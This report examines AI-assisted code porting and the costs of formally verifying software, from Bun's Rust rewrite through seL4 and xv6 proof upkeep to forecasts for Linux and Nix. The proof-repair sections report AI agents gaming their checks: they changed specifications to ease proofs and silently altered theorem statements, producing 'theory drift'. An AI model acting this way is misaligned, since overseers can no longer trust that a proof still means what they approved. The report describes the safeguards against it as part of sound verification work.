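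### Defects after Bun's merge

Sumner merged the Rust version into Bun's main codebase on May 14, when it passed every test. By July, users and developers had found 19 new defects, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but did something different:

- Zig's `assert` always evaluates the expression it checks. Rust's `debug_assert!` drops the expression from release builds. One such expression also registered a file for automatic reloading, so reloading sometimes failed in the released program but worked in the developers' own builds.
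- When converting certain text with an odd number of bytes, the Zig code ignored the last byte. The Rust code panicked.
- An agent filled in a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048. This reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects reached the limit.

The last mistake also exposed an old error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. Near the new limit, the program tried to use a position one past the end of a list, and Rust's bounds check stopped the program. The Zig version ran without such checks on macOS and Linux, so it would have written outside the list.

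Nineteen defects in half a million lines is a good result for a port this fast, but the count includes only the defects people noticed. An attempt to prove that the two versions behave alike would have failed at each of the nineteen, including those a million checks missed.

In July, after the rewrite, about 4 percent of Bun's Rust code was inside unsafe blocks, often because it called the C and C++ libraries that Bun still uses. *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), a digest of the project's changes, lists 36 security issues fixed in the week of the merge, some of which may date from the Zig version.

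The program improved in other respects. Sumner counted 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the Rust version fixes. In one test that runs the same task 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6.7 GB to 0.6 GB. Prisma (2026), a company that runs customers' applications on Bun, reports that the new version handled failures that the old one could not. Rust may not account for all of these improvements, since the team was also fixing old problems at the time. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Zig's creator, Kelley (2026), argues that Bun's main problem had been the quality of its code.

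The first stable release came on August 20, 14 weeks after the merge (Bun, 2026). Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists several release dates the team promised and missed, and points to more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision. The $165,000 excludes work after the merge, such as 11 rounds of security review.

### A million lines per engineer per month

In December 2025, Galen Hunt of Microsoft advertised for an engineer to help eliminate all of the company's C and C++ by 2030. The team's guiding goal was "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". Four days later, after the post had attracted wide attention, Hunt said the project was research to make migration between languages possible. He said that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows in Rust with AI, and that Rust was not necessarily the final choice of language.

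Sumner's port ran at about 1.5 million lines per month, faster than Hunt's goal. But measured up to the first stable release, the pace was about 150,000 lines per month, and by then more than one person was working on the port.

Arie van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, objects that the slogan may persuade boards of banks and government agencies to wait for AI to solve their legacy problems. Van Deursen lists work they should start now: separating the system into parts, finding out what it is supposed to do, making its code more uniform, building thorough tests, and arranging for old and new components to run side by side. A translation can't safely begin without this work. Bun's 11-day port, for example, was possible because its developers had spent years building tests, and few owners of old payment or tax systems have a comparable test suite.

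### Replacing the code and proving the replacement

Translating code into Rust can make a later proof cheaper, because the compiler has already ruled out most memory errors. The Cogent language made proofs about the file system BilbyFS cheaper in the same way. Bradley and Sastry's budget includes three verification experts for this reason.

Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library announced on November 28, relies on proof instead of Rust. Language models wrote all of it in assembly, the human-readable form of processor instructions, which offers none of Rust's protection. Its developers, who have long maintained other cryptographic libraries, used Lean to prove that each algorithm's code computes what the specification requires, always has well-defined behaviour, and doesn't reveal secret values through its running time. The library includes every algorithm used by a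 popular Python cryptography library, in versions for six kinds of processor.

Because each new version needs a proof, the developers can let AI try elaborate optimizations without reading the code it produces. They still have to read the specifications of the algorithms and the models of the six processor types, which language models also wrote.

This method doesn't require showing that the new code matches the old, because the proofs compare the assembly with a specification of each algorithm. Nobody has to reproduce the quirks of OpenSSL or any other existing library. The method suits cryptography because public standards define most of the algorithms exactly. OpenSSL also handles certificates and encrypted connections, which Verified Garbage's proofs don't cover. For connections, Verified Garbage's developers supply the algorithms to rustls, an existing Rust library.

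## Keeping proofs up to date and getting verified code into use

A proof covers one version of a program. Whenever a maintainer edits the code, someone has to repair the proof, or the new version is unverified. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis thought in 1979 that this would defeat verification, because a tiny edit can have large consequences. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) quotes their claim that "the discontinuous nature of programming sounds the death knell for verification".

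### How an edit breaks a proof

For example, the corrected version of Lim and colleagues' small invented library, which reads data in pieces, has the invariant `h.pos` ≤ `h.cap`, meaning that a program has never read more bytes than there are. If a maintainer makes `read` copy bytes faster, someone has to prove again that `read` meets its specification and preserves the invariant. The proofs about the other functions still hold, because they depend only on what `read` does, not on how it does it.

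Now suppose the maintainer lets programs skip past the end of the data, as Unix does with files. The edit may be three lines long, but `h.pos` can now exceed `h.cap`, so every proof that used the invariant fails. Some of the code may also now be wrong. For example, a function that computes the bytes remaining as `h.cap` − `h.pos` would return an enormous number whenever `h.pos` is the larger of the two, because C's type for sizes has no negative values.

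In the earlier example of a program with 100 functions and 20 invariants, rewriting one function puts at most 20 of the 2,000 proofs in doubt. Changing one invariant puts 100 proofs in doubt, plus any others that relied on it.

A proof can also fail when its theorem is still true. For example, Rocq's `intros` command names assumptions automatically. A small change to a theorem can change those names, and later steps that use the old names fail, as the survey *QED at Large* (2020) explains.

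### Six years of changes to seL4

The seL4 team has kept its proofs up to date since 2009. After each change, an automatic check identifies the parts of the proof that no longer work. Klein and colleagues give the cost of several changes:

| Change to seL4 | Work to build it | Work to verify it again |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About 1 day | 2–3 days |
| System call that combines existing ones | 1 day | Under a quarter of a person-month |
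| New scheduling method, with one new invariant | Not given | 9 person-months |
| Reply capabilities | Not given | About 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |

Adding reply capabilities took the most proof work for the size of the change. In seL4, a capability gives a program the right to use some part of the system. A reply capability lets a program answer one message, so the kernel creates it when the message arrives and deletes it straight after use. Before this change, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions. The team had to prove that those conditions held on many new paths through the code. Where they didn't, it had to write special-case proofs or change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

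This change affected less than 5 percent of the code but took 17 percent of the original proof effort, so each line took more than three times as much effort as in the first proof. Adding interrupts and page tables changed 12 percent of the Haskell prototype and added another 37 percent, yet verifying them took only 32 percent of the effort already spent. These features mostly needed new invariants and left the old ones nearly unchanged.

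The number of lines in an edit is therefore a poor guide to its cost. Gerwin Klein (2015) told users on the project's mailing list that predicting the cost of a new proof was "a bit of a black art", but that the team could keep up with the work. Verified code also needs fewer edits, because the team no longer has to fix implementation bugs in it. That would be a considerable saving for a library like curl, whose developers planned to fix 22 security flaws in a single release.

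Upkeep also affects which changes people make. Two of seL4's developers, in a 2013 review quoted in *QED at Large*, called verification "a powerful disincentive to changing the kernel". The team tries out new features without proofs, and some stay unverified for a long time. By 2014, the fastest unverified version took 188 processor cycles to deliver a simple message, while the verified one took 227. The team could have verified the faster code but did not always think the gain was worth the work.

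The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) aims to show that programs can't learn secrets from timing. The work had to disturb the existing proofs as little as possible, so it began with a separate model.

### Repairing the xv6 proof after each recompile

The xv6 proof ought to be much harder to maintain, because it is about the compiled file. Adding one line of C can shift the address of every function after it and change the instructions that call them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human experts would be willing to repair all the proofs after every recompile.

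Their agents made 26 such updates. For the 25 with surviving records, the median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. Times ranged from two minutes to 12.2 hours. The slowest update took that long because a new check in the C code had changed a specification and most of the kernel's addresses had moved. Together, the 25 updates took 39.5 hours, or 1.8 percent of the agents' time on the project.

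The updates became cheap partly because the researchers had the agents build tools for them. The proofs now refer to most addresses by name, and scripts regenerate the descriptions of the compiled instructions. Each function's specification, instructions and proof are also in separate files. When they were in one file, agents often changed a specification to make its proof easier.

The processor model also changed three times. Two updates took 0.8 and 1.7 hours. The third, which corrected the bug in how the model updates page tables, took 10.9 hours because the proofs about page tables needed revising.

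As with seL4, changing an existing specification or invariant was the slowest kind of work. The agents wrote new proofs with little supervision but tended to revert to the original design when asked to revise old ones. Checking everything from scratch takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, which is a long wait for developers used to quick tests. The Lean translation compiles about five times faster.

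### Other evidence on AI proof repair

Some repairs hardly need AI. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tests whether proofs still work after the program is reorganised. Many proofs broke because the new version of the program had an extra helper function. Adding one name to the proof, usually the helper's, repaired 109 of the 139 failures where this fix could be applied. AI-written proofs were also less fragile than the benchmark's own. Among proofs of 10 to 30 lines, the AI-written ones survived 43.0 percent of the changes, while the benchmark's survived 10.8 percent.

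For larger repairs, *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes ACDC, a system that tests a verified compiler, has an agent fix the defects it finds, and updates the correctness proofs to match. Its developers know of no earlier system in which automatic repairs to code trigger automatic updates to proofs.

Repairing proofs also gives an AI repeated chances to change what a theorem means. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (2026), the most worrying behaviour was that the model silently changed statements to make them easier to prove. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) calls the long-term result "theory drift". It describes a set of Isabelle proofs edited with ChatGPT, with each edit accepted one at a time. A later comparison with the original outline showed changes to definitions,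 assumptions and the main claims.

For routine updates, automatic checks like CryptoProver's can prevent this by protecting the top-level theorem and its definitions. When a new feature requires a new specification, a person has to read what changed.

### A year's upkeep for a small library

The xv6 records are enough to estimate a yearly bill. At the central list price of $104,000 for 2,153 hours, an hour of agent time costs about $48. The updates needed about four prompts per agent-hour. If each prompt takes ten minutes of work by a person who costs $139,000 a year, that adds about $52, for a total of about $100 per agent-hour.

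Leaving out the slowest update, the other 24 averaged 1.14 hours, or $114. The slowest cost about $1,220. For a library that changes n times a year, where a fraction q of the changes alter a specification,

> yearly upkeep = n × [(1 − q) × $114 + q × $1,220]

The table assumes a library the size of xv6 with 200 changes a year. The last column compares the upkeep with the estimated $196,000 cost of the original proof.

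| Changes that alter a specification | Yearly upkeep | Share of the original cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $23,000 | 12% |
| 4% | $32,000 | 16% |
| 20% | $67,000 | 34% |

In the last case, three years of upkeep would cost as much as the first proof. Entirely new code would add about $9,000 for 300 lines, at xv6's $29 per line. Doing the work by hand would be far more expensive. The seL4 team's figure for small optimisations is two to three days per change, and at that rate 200 changes would keep more than two people busy all year.

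Maintainers could save money by verifying only their releases. If shifted addresses account for nearly all of the routine cost, verifying ten releases a year would reduce the middle estimate from $32,000 to about $11,000. But a bug might go unnoticed until the next release.

These figures come from a single small kernel, and most of its updates were mechanical. None was comparable to the addition of reply capabilities to seL4. A change like that would take a person 11 working days even if AI made the work 20 times faster.

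### Why people don't switch to verified software

Verified code is useful only if people run it, and several well-known projects have struggled to find users. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes three examples.

miTLS is a verified implementation of TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. Researchers developed it over ten years, but it has far fewer users than the unverified OpenSSL. The two libraries offer different functions to the programs that call them, so switching would mean rewriting parts of every such program.

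CompCert has a few users in safety-critical industries. Its compiled code can be slower because nobody has verified some of the aggressive optimisations that other compilers use. Most companies notice slower software every day but rarely have trouble with compiler bugs.

HACL\* is a verified cryptography library whose C code a tool generates from a higher-level description. The code's style was an obstacle when Firefox adopted the library. Generated code may be correct but still have variable names, comments and a layout that a project's developers wouldn't accept from a colleague. The developers also have to debug it, often without knowing the tools that produced it, and it may need a different compiler or not support some of their platforms.

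AI should help with several of these problems. An agent can adapt verified code to an existing interface or build system, and cheaper proofs let developers verify more optimisations. Verified code can be fast, as Amazon showed with a verified authorization engine that was three times as fast as the old one. But Amazon's engineers were replacing their own company's software, so they didn't have to persuade outsiders to adopt it.

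### Patches are easier to accept, but someone has to read them

Verifying the code that people already run avoids most of these obstacles. The interface, speed and style stay the same, and maintainers only have to accept fixes for the bugs that the proof exposes. Outsiders can keep the proof in a separate repository, so the maintainers don't need to learn Rocq or Lean.

One fix from the xv6 project shows how a proof can help a patch get accepted. Two processes that created and deleted files at the same time could leave a file's disk record in use until the next reboot. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had a fix, but it worked differently from the rest of the file system, and they worried that it might break something else. After proving the kernel correct with the fix in place, they added the fix to the official version. However, Kaashoek helped write xv6, so they didn't have to persuade an outside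 maintainer.

Anthropic's recent experience suggests how hard that can be. Its Project Glasswing uses AI to find flaws in important software, including open-source projects. By November 2, 2026, the project's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 flaws as patched out of 5,087 reported (Anthropic, 2026). The 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026). The share of flaws fixed is 4 percent by the ledger's count and 12 percent by the dashboard's.

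Lack of time is only part of the explanation. The ledger grew by 4,613 entries between September and November, so many of the reports are probably recent. But VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that the ledger gained only 15 fixes over the same period. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and takes a harsh view of the project.

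Many of the reports were also wrong or unimportant. Curl's developers published 34 of them, of which they rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Anthropic has difficulty with checking too, and says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws because it lacked reviewers. Its new service sends maintainers proposed fixes along with the reports, according to Gooding's *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (2026). This saves maintainers the work of writing fixes, but they still have to decide whether each one is right.

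Better evidence may speed up that decision. KIberblick runs its own AI search for flaws, and checks and demonstrates each one before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80 percent of the 120 flaws it reported in 15 projects. The sample is small and the figures are KIberblick's own, but they suggest that maintainers act on reports they can trust.

Formal verification can supply that kind of evidence, as OSS-Verify's proofs about patches show, so maintainers would spend less time deciding whether a report is real. They would still have to read and release the patch, and who should pay them for this is a separate question.

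### Certificates and equipment that lasts for decades

A patch doesn't protect a system until it is installed. In aircraft, medical implants and industrial equipment, even a small fix may need recertification first, because assessors generally approve a particular version of a product.

That review could cost far more than repairing the proof. If a fix to a kernel of seL4's size required assessors to repeat 5 percent of an $8.7 million certification, the review would cost $435,000. The average xv6 update, by comparison, cost about $160. Cheaper proofs will reduce the cost of review only if assessors accept a proof in place of some of their own checks.

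Isolating critical code can limit how much has to be reviewed after an update. Klein and colleagues describe devices that run highly critical code beside less critical code on one processor. If a verified kernel guarantees that the less critical code can't interfere with the critical code, the manufacturer can update the less critical code without having the critical code certified again. The kernel also has to guarantee that critical code runs on time, which seL4's correctness proof does not cover.

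Operators are cautious as well. Where equipment has to run without interruption, organisations can be reluctant to install even critical security patches, as *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes, and more reluctant to install entirely new code. Many wait to do so until they replace the machine. If a factory replaces its controllers at an even rate over 20 years, only a quarter of them will run verified software five years after it becomes available. Updating the existing controllers would be quicker, but the factory may have to stop production to do it.

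## Estimates for Linux, Nix and other whole ecosystems

Two forecasts disagree about whether verification can soon scale from single programs to whole collections of software. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* predicts that projects much over 500,000 lines will remain too large to verify for the next few years unless there is a breakthrough in AI proof writing. Theorem, which built OSS-Verify with Anthropic, forecasts that 95 percent of the machine code in the Nix package collection will have proofs by the end of 2027. Nix is a tool for building and installing software, and its collection has more than 100,000 packages, from tiny libraries to web browsers.

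### A limit of 500,000 lines

The first forecast assumes that proof effort grows with the square of program size, as it seemed to for seL4. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* applies this to Linux, using the seL4 team's optimistic figure of 8 person-years for a kernel of 10,000 lines. At 40 million lines, Linux is 4,000 times as long, so verifying it would take

> 8 × 4,000² = 128 million person-years.

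Under linear growth, Linux would take 20 × 4,000 = 80,000 person-years, even with seL4's actual 20 person-years as the reference. At the $139,000 per person-year used throughout, that is about $11 billion, which a large government could afford. The quadratic estimate is nearly $18 trillion.

The limit of 500,000 lines also depends on how much AI speeds up the work. The article cites competition mathematics, where the best models finished the AIME exam in about 100 seconds with over 90 percent of the answers right, while people get three hours. That suggests a speed-up of about 100 times. It also cites two studies of software engineering, one finding that AI made developers 56 percent faster and the other that it made them 19 percent slower. The article estimates a speed-up of 3 to 10 times over the next few years, because verifying real software is much messier than solving exam problems.

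The Move borrow checker fits that range, with a speed-up of four to five times based on figures from Lean's developers, Lean FRO (2026). The speed-up was about 20 times for xv6 and 350 times for the textbook that Theorem translated.

If verification effort grows with the square of program size, even these higher speed-ups would not make verifying Linux feasible. With the article's maximum budget of 7,500 person-years, a speed-up of 20 would allow a program of about 870,000 lines, and a speed-up of 350 would allow 3.6 million, less than a tenth of Linux. If growth is closer to linear, the limit was probably already too low.

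### The same programs at xv6's price

The article recommends that funders start with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, and names five candidates. The table gives two rough prices for each, extrapolated from the xv6 proof's estimated cost of $196,000 for 6,657 lines. Both use the article's line counts, but one assumes that cost grows linearly with program size and the other assumes that it grows quadratically.

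| Program | What it does | Lines | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | Runs virtual machines for Amazon's cloud | 50,000 | $1.5 million | $11 million |
| zlib | Compression | 55,000 | $1.6 million | $13 million |
| libcurl | Transfers data over networks | 149,000 | $4.4 million | $98 million |
| KVM | Runs virtual machines inside Linux | 150,000 | $4.4 million | $100 million |
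| SQLite | Database | 156,000 | $4.6 million | $108 million |
| Linux | Operating system kernel | 40 million | $1.2 billion | $7.1 trillion |

For the small programs, the two columns differ by a factor of 7 to 24. A funder could find out which is more accurate by paying to verify zlib or Firecracker first. For Linux, the columns differ by a factor of about 6,000, and neither is likely to be right.

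Linux is somewhere between one tangled program and a collection of separate ones. Suppose, using invented sizes, that it has a core of a million lines in which everything depends on everything else, and 3,900 drivers of 10,000 lines each that depend only on the core. If the cost of each piece grows with the square of its length, the core would cost $4.4 billion and the drivers $1.7 billion. The total of $6.1 billion is less than a thousandth of the quadratic figure in the table, so the estimate depends heavily on whether people can separate the parts. Linux makes that difficult because its drivers run with full control of the machine, and someone would have to prove that each one never damages the rest.

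These prices are all for a theorem roughly as demanding as xv6's. They leave out the work of deciding what Linux should do, which would be far greater than for xv6, a teaching kernel with a textbook.

### Sixteen percent of CPython

A recent project on CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, gives some evidence about codebases near the 500,000-line limit. CPython has hundreds of thousands of lines of C and a large standard library. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, describe how they had Claude Opus 5.5 work through it one function at a time:

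1. An agent copies the C function into Lean, line by line.
2. The project tests the copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs.
3. The agent proves theorems about the copy, and Lean checks them.
4. A second agent, which did not write any of this, reviews the work and accepts or rejects it.

The project had 613,318 lines of Lean by November 9, 2026, and 4,071 functions had passed review. This covered 16 percent of CPython. The agents also produced 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

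If the rest takes as many lines per function, the whole of CPython would need about 3.8 million lines of Lean. At xv6's rate of 8 cents per line, that would cost about $310,000, or twice as much if a line of Lean takes twice the work of a line of Rocq. The article's formula, with a tenfold speed-up, gives 5,000 person-years for a program of 500,000 lines.

The gap is so large mainly because the two figures are for different work. Only tests connect the Lean copies to the C code, so if the tests miss a copying mistake, a theorem about the copy would not apply to the real function. Proving facts about separate functions also avoids most of the invariants that made seL4 expensive. The agents have finished 35 percent of the built-in types but only 10 percent of the interpreter's core, where functions probably depend on one another most. If lines per function rise as they work through the core,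 that will be some of the first evidence of how AI proof effort grows in a large program.

Replacing a program like CPython may be easier than verifying it. OpenNET reports that Anthropic, in its experiments, had AI write a Rust interpreter for a subset of Python and used the proof tool Verus on it. An interpreter for a subset can't replace CPython, though, because existing programs rely on Python's edge cases.

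### Theorem's forecast for Nix

Theorem bases its forecast on measurements of AI models instead of line counts. It estimates that proving OpenSSL would cost about $220,000. Across seven models, it found that the speed of proving doubled every two months. Extrapolating that trend, Theorem expects proofs for 95 percent of the machine code in the Nix collection by the end of 2027, at a cost of about $134 million.

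The property is almost certainly the one from OSS-Verify, that a program exits normally and makes no memory errors. The $220,000 price for verifying OpenSSL also suggests this. At xv6's cost per line, that would pay for a functional correctness proof of about 7,500 lines, which is fewer than four lines for each of OpenSSL's more than 2,000 public functions.

$220,000 is a low price even for proving crash-freedom. OSS-Verify's typical proof has 33 lines per machine instruction, which at 8 cents per line comes to about $2.70 per instruction. At that rate, $220,000 would pay for about 82,000 instructions, or 41 for each public function. Either Theorem expects large savings from reusing proofs and using fewer tokens, or the price covers only some of the paths through the library, or both. If "proved" means that a theorem covers one path through a piece of code, 95 percent of Nix could be proved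 and still contain many memory errors on other paths.

The two forecasts contradict each other less than they seem to, because the Linux forecast concerns everything the program should do, while Theorem's forecast for Nix concerns crashes. Theorem could be right about Nix even if proving the functional correctness of Linux remained prohibitively expensive.

Theorem also has a commercial interest in the forecast. VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI written bugs before they ship* describes it as a start-up that has raised $6 million and combines formal verification with AI models trained to write and check proofs. Its co-founder Jason Gross co-wrote Anthropic's report on the 123 libraries. The forecast may still be right, but an outside measurement of the doubling time would be useful because nearly everything else depends on it.

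### If progress is slower

The following calculation tests how much the forecast depends on the two-month trend. The spending schedule is an assumption. Suppose Theorem spends r dollars per month at an even rate, and the cost of a given proof halves every d months. After T months, it has completed work that would cost

> W = r × (d / ln 2) × (2^(T/d) − 1)

at today's prices. Solving for T gives the time needed for a fixed amount of work:

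> T = d × log₂(1 + W × ln 2 / (r × d))

Spending $134 million evenly over the 14 months from November 2026 to December 2027 gives r = $9.6 million a month. If costs halve every two months (d = 2), they halve seven times in that period and end at 1/128 of today's. The forecast therefore implies that proving 95 percent of Nix with today's models would cost about $3.5 billion, which is W. The table keeps W and r at these values and changes d.

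| Cost halves every | Total cost | Finished | Machine code proved by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $134 million | December 2027 | 95% |
| 3 months | $184 million | June 2028 | 27% |
| 4 months | $230 million | November 2028 | 15% |
| 6 months | $312 million | July 2029 | 9% |
| 12 months | $513 million | April 2031 | 6% |
| Never | $3.5 billion | 2057 | 4% |

The speed of progress affects the completion date much more than the total cost. At a sixth of the speed, the project would cost about four times as much, because most of the spending would still happen after prices had fallen. But if costs halve every three months instead of every two, Theorem will have proved only about a quarter of the collection by its deadline, rather than nearly all of it.

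A different spending schedule changes the totals but not this pattern. At a flat $100 million per year, $134 million lasts 16 months, slightly past the deadline, and buys work that would cost about $6.3 billion at today's prices. If costs halved only once a year, the same work at the same spending rate would take five and a half years and cost about $550 million.

Mistakes about today's prices matter less if the trend holds. Leip calls x86 notably harder to model than RISC-V, which OSS-Verify used. If this and other difficulties made the work ten times as expensive as Theorem thinks, the project would take less than seven months longer and cost another $63 million, assuming costs halve every two months. If costs halve only once a year, it would take over three years longer and cost another $375 million.

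The forecast will also be hard to check early. With d = 2, Theorem would complete about half of all the proofs in the last two months, and would have proved only about 5 percent of the collection by the end of April 2027. A figure of 2 percent at that point would be cause for concern, since annual halving would give roughly the same result.

### Is two months plausible?

The forecast requires a trend measured on seven models to continue for seven more doublings, a 128-fold improvement. With so few models, one unusually good or bad one can change the slope a lot. If newer models are faster at the measured tasks mainly because they do routine steps faster, the trend will slow once those steps make up little of the remaining work.

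AI has progressed more slowly on other measures. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half of the time. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates that this length doubled about every 135 days in 2025, every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer run. If the cost of proofs halved every 135 days, the Nix project would finish at the end of 2028 for about $250 million. If it halved every 210 days, the project would finish in late 2029 for about $350 million. This comparison is loose because it uses task length as a proxy for price, and the figures are more than a year old.

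Speed and cost can also change at different rates. A model that proves twice as fast by using half as many tokens halves the bill only if the price per token stays the same, and the most capable models tend to have higher prices. Competition, however, pushes prices down. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. That makes a steep decline believable but doesn't establish whether the right number is two months or six.

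The same uncertainty affects the first forecast. Under quadratic growth from xv6, Linux would take about 24 million person-years to verify, and reducing that to 7,500 would require a further 3,200-fold speed-up, or about 12 doublings. That would take two years if the speed-up from AI doubled every two months, or twelve years if it doubled once a year. Someone who fully believed in Theorem's trend could therefore accept quadratic growth and still expect a verified Linux before 2030.

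But that would require human work to shrink as fast as the AI's. Human work doesn't halve every two months, and in the xv6 project it made up nearly half of the estimated cost. If each of 100,000 Nix packages took one day of someone's time to read the harness, settle what counts as legal use and discuss patches with the maintainers, the total would be about 455 person-years, or $63 million, which is almost half of Theorem's budget.

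### The last five percent

A target of 95 percent lets Theorem leave out the hardest code, which can save a lot of human work. In its own textbook project, nearly all the human work went into half a percent of the statements. Theorem reports that AI models translated 97 percent without help. People then spent about two days on six extremely difficult ones, after which the models could finish the remaining 2.5 percent.

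The hardest code to verify in Nix probably includes browsers, kernels and language runtimes, which are also among the programs that attackers most want to break. If five percent of the collection's machine code is left out, that may well include several of these programs.

In June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, made predictions for compilers, Linux and a chip, all with a deadline of the end of 2027. How ambitious these are depends on what counts as verified. AI agents have already written small compilers with correctness proofs, so another new one would be a modest step, whereas proving that GCC compiles every C program correctly would mean dealing with decades of optimisations. For Linux, OSS-Verify's results suggest that a proof that selected system calls never crash is conceivable. At xv6's cost per line, proving functional correctness for the whole kernel would cost over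 a billion dollars, even if the cost grew only linearly with code size.

### Software outside the forecasts

Linux and Nix are convenient targets because anyone can download them. Much critical software is closed, including the programs that run factories, hospitals and banks. Machine-code proofs help a little because they don't need the source code, so a hospital could in principle pay for a proof about a device it already owns. But when the proof exposes a bug, only the manufacturer can fix it. Industrial equipment also uses many kinds of processor and specialised hardware. Each kind needs its own mathematical model, and the cost of that model is spread over far fewer programs than for x86.

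Neither estimate includes COBOL. At the same cost per line as xv6, verifying Bank of New York Mellon's 343 million lines alone would cost about $10 billion, not including the cost of building the COBOL semantics and mainframe model that the proofs would need. Proving only that the programs don't crash would be cheaper but less useful, since a bank has more to fear from miscalculations than from crashes.

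Both forecasts also leave out the cost of finding out what old software is supposed to do. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* points out that decades of informal decisions about such software are scattered across emails, bug reports and social media posts. Unlike the cost of proof, this cost may rise as the people who remember those decisions retire.

Even among the open-source targets, browsers, databases and most servers run many threads at once. OSS-Verify's theorems don't cover concurrency, and nobody has yet estimated the cost of verifying a concurrent program a hundred times the size of xv6.

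Verifying code also doesn't prevent configuration mistakes. Amazon's verified authorization engine correctly applies whatever rules a customer writes, so if those rules accidentally give everyone access to a database, the engine will let everyone in. Verified software can also be left with default passwords or open network ports. Nix packages contain scripts and settings files as well as machine code, and a theorem about 95 percent of the instructions would not cover those files.

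## What verified software would be worth

Verifying software is worthwhile when it costs less than the harm it prevents, including losses to users as well as developers. Spending Theorem's figure of $134 million to verify Nix would be justified if it prevented a billion dollars of damage, but most of the money would be wasted if attackers got in with stolen passwords instead. Estimates of the harm prevented are even rougher than estimates of the cost.

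### When a proof pays for itself

Let H be the average yearly harm from a program's flaws, whoever suffers it, and f the share of that harm that a proof would prevent. If the first proof costs C and upkeep costs U a year, then over T years the proof pays when

> f × H × T > C + U × T

For a library the size of xv6, a proof written with AI would cost about $196,000, plus about $32,000 a year for upkeep, or $356,000 over five years. If the proof prevented half the harm from the library's flaws, it would pay for itself over that period if those flaws would otherwise cost the world more than about $142,000 a year. A proof written by hand at seL4's $362 per line, with two people on upkeep, would have cost $3.8 million over five years, raising the threshold to $1.5 million a year.

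Kleppmann expects verification to spread mainly because AI is reducing the cost of proofs, which for most systems has exceeded the cost of the bugs they would eliminate. He also argues that developers have too little reason to prevent bugs because users bear most of the cost. If the library's developer bears 5 percent of the harm, the proof would save the developer money only if total harm exceeded $2.8 million a year. If total harm is between $142,000 and $2.8 million a year, the proof is worth buying for users and the developer combined, but the developer has no financial reason to buy it.

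Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in OpenSSL in 2014, let attackers read secret keys and other data from the memory of at least half a million servers. Bradley and Sastry put the cleanup cost at $500 million or more, at a time when OpenSSL had five core developers. Theorem's $220,000 proof of OpenSSL would pay for itself if it removed a one-in-2,300 chance of another loss that size. However, the proof would have to cover the faulty function, and one based on a fuzz harness might not.

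Kleppmann also expects AI to increase the demand for proofs, because people could check a proof instead of reviewing AI-written code. At the salary used throughout, reviewing code at 50 lines per hour costs about $1.60 per line, while the xv6 proof cost $29 per line. A full proof would have to become about 18 times cheaper to match the price of review, though it gives far stronger evidence that the code is correct.

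### Where the benefit figures come from

The most careful estimate of total losses is about $500 billion a year, from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a report for the research organisation GovAI. It has three parts:

| Part | Starting point | Main assumptions | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of individuals | $49 per US adult, from a survey of about 10,000 people | The six crimes surveyed are 30% of the total; losses scale with GDP | About $200 billion |
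| Losses of businesses and governments | $726 per UK business for its worst incident | Other incidents triple the cost; losses scale with GDP | About $200 billion |
| Defence | About $200 billion of security spending | Half of it goes on prevention | About $100 billion |

The business figure starts from a UK government survey. In one year, 43 percent of businesses had a breach or attack, 16 percent of those suffered a bad outcome, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. Multiplying these and converting to dollars gives $726 per business. Lukosiute and colleagues multiply this by 3 to account for other incidents, a factor they call a subjective judgement, then by 1.4 million businesses, 1.8 to include the public sector, and 32 to cover the world. The result is about $176 billion, which they round up.

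The figure for individuals is less certain. The six crimes made up about 30 percent of cases in 2019 but 14 percent in 2024, as investment and cryptocurrency scams grew. The calculation uses 30 percent, and using 14 percent instead would raise the total from $200 billion to about $440 billion.

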